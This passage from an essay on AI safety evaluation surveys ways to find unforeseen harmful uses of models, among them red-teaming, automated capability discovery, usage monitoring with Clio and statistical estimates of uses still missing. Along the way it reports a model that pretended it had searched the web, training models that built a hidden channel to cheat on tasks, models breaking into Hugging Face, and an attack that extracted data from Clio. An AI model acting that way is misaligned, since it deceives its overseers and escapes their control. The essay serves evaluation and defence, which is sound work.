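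The naval games are good evidence that players can discover how to use a machine that hardly exists yet, but weaker evidence about AI, because the Navy had years to check its rules against real ships and correct them. Games also go wrong when players don't understand the people they are playing. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that such players act as they themselves would, an error known as mirror imaging. For example, software engineers who play fraudsters will probably attack the software, whereas a real fraudster might phone the receptionist.

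A two-day war game with 20 players takes 40 person-days of work. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that AI can run games repeatedly in minutes. This takes much less human work, but copies of one model may keep producing the same ideas. There is little public evidence that AI developers or government institutes routinely use grids, premortems or war games to look for unlisted uses.

### People from other trades

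An idea that is very rare among the public may be fairly common in one trade. Suppose that one user in a million would think of a certain harmful use, that all of these users are locksmiths, and that one user in 10,000 is a locksmith. Then one locksmith in 100 would think of it. A team of 50 random testers would almost certainly miss it, but including one locksmith would raise the team's chance of finding it to about 1 in 100. This is a good reason to recruit testers from many trades, including mundane ones.

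Developers already bring in outside red-teamers, as OpenAI did for the image abilities of o3. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a study of how people score red-teaming, describes manual work as still critical for finding new kinds of attack, although automated methods are spreading. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends adding AI specialists to the teams that test computer security. That should help the teams find weaknesses in AI systems, but neither AI nor security specialists have much reason to think of uses outside their fields.

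The instructions matter as much as the recruitment. If evaluators pay people to get past a model's refusals on a listed harm, they will mostly receive clever wordings of requests they already knew about. To find unlisted uses, they have to pay people to come up with new purposes, including ones the model never refuses to help with. The main drawbacks are the fees, the time and the risk that somebody talks about an unreleased model.

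Evaluators could let the participants in an uplift study choose their own goals. In the virus studies that CSIS cites, the organisers set the task. An open-ended study might recruit 100 people from different trades, give half the model and half only the internet, and put them all in a simulated town with shops, banks and a council. Each would earn money for whatever they could get away with in two days. Judges who didn't know who had the model would describe what each person had done, and the evaluators would look for uses that appeared only in the group with the model.

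This is a proposal rather than an established method, and its results would be easy to misread. If three people tried the same fraud, there would be about a one in eight chance that all three had the model, even if the model made no difference. Organisers who compared dozens of uses would see several such coincidences, so they would need a second study in which new participants all attempted that fraud. Two studies of this size would cost far more than a premortem. Participants may also behave better than usual because researchers are watching.

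### Models that propose the tests

Automated capability discovery replaces the human testers with a model. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) calls the model that invents the tests the "scientist" and the model that takes them the "subject". In each round the scientist looks at a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task, with instructions and a way to score the answers. If the new task is too similar to an existing one, the scientist discards it. Otherwise the subject attempts it several times, and a program or another model marks the answers.

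With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the test for novelty, at about ten cents per task. The subject solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but couldn't make three simple changes to a sentence in order. People who reviewed a sample judged 92 per cent of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic marking. They agreed less on very difficult tasks, and the automatic marking was slightly too lenient. This is a weakness because a new dangerous ability is likely to appear first on tasks that are hard to mark.

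When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist inventing tests for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new tasks, more than twice as many as GPT-4o had, including stranger ones. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. Even after 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as scientist, about a fifth of its proposals were still new.

Later researchers have adapted the idea. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model split a subject area into capabilities, then chooses the tests likely to be most informative so that evaluators can run fewer. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) instructs its scientist model to look for tasks that could reveal surprising capabilities or failures.

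These methods find capabilities, but somebody still has to connect a capability with a harm. Lu and colleagues tested single written answers, so their experiment would not have found a use that depended on a camera, a bank account or a second person. They recommend using the method alongside existing safety tests. Models may also be weak at asking good questions. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), agents had to discover how something worked in the video game Minecraft and then apply it. The best succeeded 26 per cent of the time, and failure to identify what they needed to find out increasingly held back the most advanced models. Newer models probably do better at this, and they should certainly make better scientists than GPT-4o.

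OpenAI has tried replaying real conversations instead of inventing tasks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that people had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They then searched the replies for misbehaviour, analysing about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. They found in retrospect that the method would have caught a new behaviour in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for the answer.

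That is one success, and the fault was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of the same habit per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. A fault that appears once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Unlisted uses are harder still to find this way, because old conversations contain what people asked an old model to do. If that model couldn't do something useful, few people would have kept asking. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that old conversations may not reveal risks from a model's new abilities.

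### Watching what people do

After release, users do much of the searching, and evaluators can try to learn from them before a harmful use spreads.

With staged access, a developer admits a small group of users, waits, and then admits more. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders, and CSIS recommends such restrictions for models that are very capable at hacking. Suppose 10,000 people use a model in the first month. There's a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them thinks of a use that would occur to one person in 10,000, but only a 1 per cent chance if the use would occur to one in a million. Trusted users are also unlike criminals, so a first month in which no dangerous use appears is weak evidence about what criminals will do. Waiting also loses sales and delays benefits. A developer that lets people download a model can't take it back after the first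 stage.

Developers can also study large numbers of users' conversations with a model. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details, software groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title for each group. Analysts can then browse the groups without deciding beforehand what to look for. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, the system put 94 per cent in the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

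Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that nobody would have noticed by reading one conversation at a time. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to an automated network that produced spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned it. In October 2024, the company released a model that could operate a computer, and it ran Clio on conversations with that model because it knew that its earlier tests could not have covered every risk.

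Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also cannot show what people did after they closed the chat. Tamkin and colleagues treat its output as a source of leads for people to investigate. Clio also poses a privacy risk. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a local copy of Clio and extracted medical details from up to 65 per cent of the artificial chats they targeted. They report that several other providers have similar systems, and that Anthropic, which now calls its system Anthropic Insights, presented a pilot in August 2026 that lets outside researchers study usage.

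Incident reports can reveal harms that leave little trace in a conversation. Anthropic publishes reports on misuse it has detected, and CSIS wants government agencies to require incident reports when they buy advanced models. A useful report would include the user's purpose and skills, the model, and the other tools involved. When incident reporting fails, the usual reason is that nobody files a report, often because the victim doesn't know that anyone used AI.

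Finally, evaluators need rules about when to test again. Anthropic reassesses risk on a timetable, which is simple, but a new tool can appear the day after a test. Evaluators could list, with every reassuring result, the events that would prompt a new test. For the croissant model, these would include a dough-folding machine for under $500 and any published method that doubles the score on the photograph quiz. Someone then has to watch for these events. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend continuously monitoring research papers, patents and international commerce, which would take a few staff and produce many false alarms.

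### How many uses are still missing?

Suppose two teams search separately for harmful uses of the same model. Team A finds 40, Team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team A found 12 of Team B's 30, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all harmful uses, the total is about 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so about 42 have not been found.

Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, mention that software engineers have borrowed the method to estimate how many faults their inspectors have missed. The estimate is rough, since 9 uses in common instead of 12 would give a total of 133, and 15 would give 80.

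The estimate also assumes that the teams are independent, which working in separate rooms doesn't guarantee. Suppose there are 100 uses, half of them obvious and half obscure, and each team finds 60 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones. Each will find about 35, with 18 or 19 in common, which suggests a total of about 66. The teams will believe that they have missed about 15 uses when they have missed nearly 50. Their lists overlap a lot because the same ideas come easily to both teams, but they will take the overlap as a sign that they have found nearly everything. The estimate would be the same if there were another hundred uses that nobody on either team could imagine.

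Evaluators can also use a stream of reports to estimate how often new uses will appear. Suppose they have 200 reports of harmful uses, and 30 of these describe a use that no other report mentions. The chance that the next report describes a new use is then about 30 / 200, or 15 per cent. This is because a report picked at random from the 200 has exactly a 15 per cent chance of describing a use found in none of the other 199, and the next report should be much like one picked at random. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

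Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the estimate to software faults and call it an upper bound on the chance that a user encounters an undiscovered fault. It is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53 per cent of trials, so a cautious evaluator would add a margin. The method also needs every report, including repeats. If only one example of each use is kept, every use will appear once and the estimate will be 100 per cent.

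This estimate is also too low when testers think alike. If the 200 reports come from engineers who regularly talk to each other, more of them will describe the same few uses, and fewer uses will appear only once. The figure may correctly predict what those engineers will report next, but it is a poor guide to what locksmiths would report. Evaluators can reduce the problem by recruiting testers who resemble the people they worry about, and by calculating the figure separately for each trade.

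Evaluators can also go wrong by checking the figure every day and stopping on the first day it looks good, since by luck it will sometimes look better than it should. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) worked out an upper bound that stays valid however often evaluators check. They tried it on records of AI programming agents that showed 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 per cent.

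Ten per cent of reports could contain five new uses or five thousand. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good's method to machine learning systems, mentions Anne Chao's formula for the smallest likely number of unseen kinds. It is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If 30 uses appeared once and 20 appeared twice, the formula gives 900 / 40, so at least about 23 uses are missing.

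None of these methods measures how harmful the missing uses are. Li and colleagues state that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to show up in the sample could do unlimited damage. To be 95 per cent sure that something happens in fewer than one session in a million, evaluators would have to watch about three million sessions without seeing it. So the estimates are most useful for deciding whether to keep searching, and it is too early to stop if a fifth of the latest finds are new.

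### False alarms and dangerous lists

One objection to searching for more uses is that evaluators will be overwhelmed by imaginary harms, and the arithmetic supports it. Suppose 3 of 60 listed uses are real dangers, and a quick test flags 90 per cent of the real ones and 20 per cent of the others. It will flag about 14 uses, of which roughly one in five will be real. If the list grows to 600 with the same 3 real dangers, the test will flag about 122 uses, of which only one in 45 will be real, and people who check that many false alarms soon stop checking carefully.

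False alarms also hurt ordinary users if a developer turns each one into a filter. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety filters had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications and players discussing monsters' combat statistics in *Dungeons & Dragons*.

The National Academies committee considers a missed innovation more likely to harm national security than a failed one, which is a reason to tolerate some false alarms. But the committee was discussing what the Army should research, and an unnecessary AI safeguard could inconvenience millions of people in a way that an abandoned research project doesn't. The sensible compromise is to list possible uses freely but require much more evidence before adding a safeguard. Most entries need only a sentence about what would make them worrying. A few deserve a quick test, and only those that still look worrying afterward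 deserve a thorough one.

The other objection is that a list of harmful uses would be very helpful to anyone who wanted to cause harm. This is true, and the better the evaluators did their job, the more helpful the list would be. But refusing to look is also risky. According to the National Academies, Germany tested a way to blind radar with strips of metal during the Second World War, then ended the programme for fear that Britain would learn of it. Britain developed the same method anyway and used it against German radar, and the Germans had no good defence.

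In that story, both sides already had the idea. If a use has occurred to only one tester, publishing it might be the main way criminals hear of it. Developers can publish how they searched, how many uses they found and how many they estimate they missed, while giving the details only to people who can test or block those uses. CSIS similarly asks developers to disclose enough about their methods for others to audit them, but not instructions for misuse. Some outsiders should still see the full list, because otherwise a developer could leave out an awkward entry without anyone else knowing.

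### Getting a finding to someone who can act

Finding a new use doesn't help if nobody acts on it, as happened with Taylor's letter about radar. A recent case at OpenAI looks like an uptake failure. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Weeks earlier, according to a timeline that CSIS describes, models in training had used shared computer systems to coordinate ways of cheating on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI discovered this when it caused an outage, fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, and they later used it during the break-in. OpenAI had treated the behaviour as a fault to repair, when it was also a warning about what the models might do next.

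Sometimes the people who know about a development don't talk to the people who decide how to respond to it. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had been reading about China's progress in published papers. They recommend giving decision-makers an official devil's advocate, whose job is to make them prepare for events they think unlikely. They also want reviews of a surprise to examine why leaders ignored the warnings and what harm their inaction caused, because leaders can otherwise escape responsibility for their own choices by blaming a failure to warn them.

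A developer can build much of this into its routine. Suppose a tester discovers that bakery chains could use the croissant model to steal their rivals' methods. The people who run the filter are responsible only for beginners, so they may reasonably think this isn't their problem. The tester should therefore send a one-page report to one named manager who has the authority to delay the release. The report should include the use, the evidence, the harm, the cheapest next test and what the tester wants the manager to do. The manager must reply in writing within, say, ten working days. If she decides to do nothing, she must give her reasons and sign them, and the tester can take the report and her reply to the company's board or, where the law provides for it, to a regulator.
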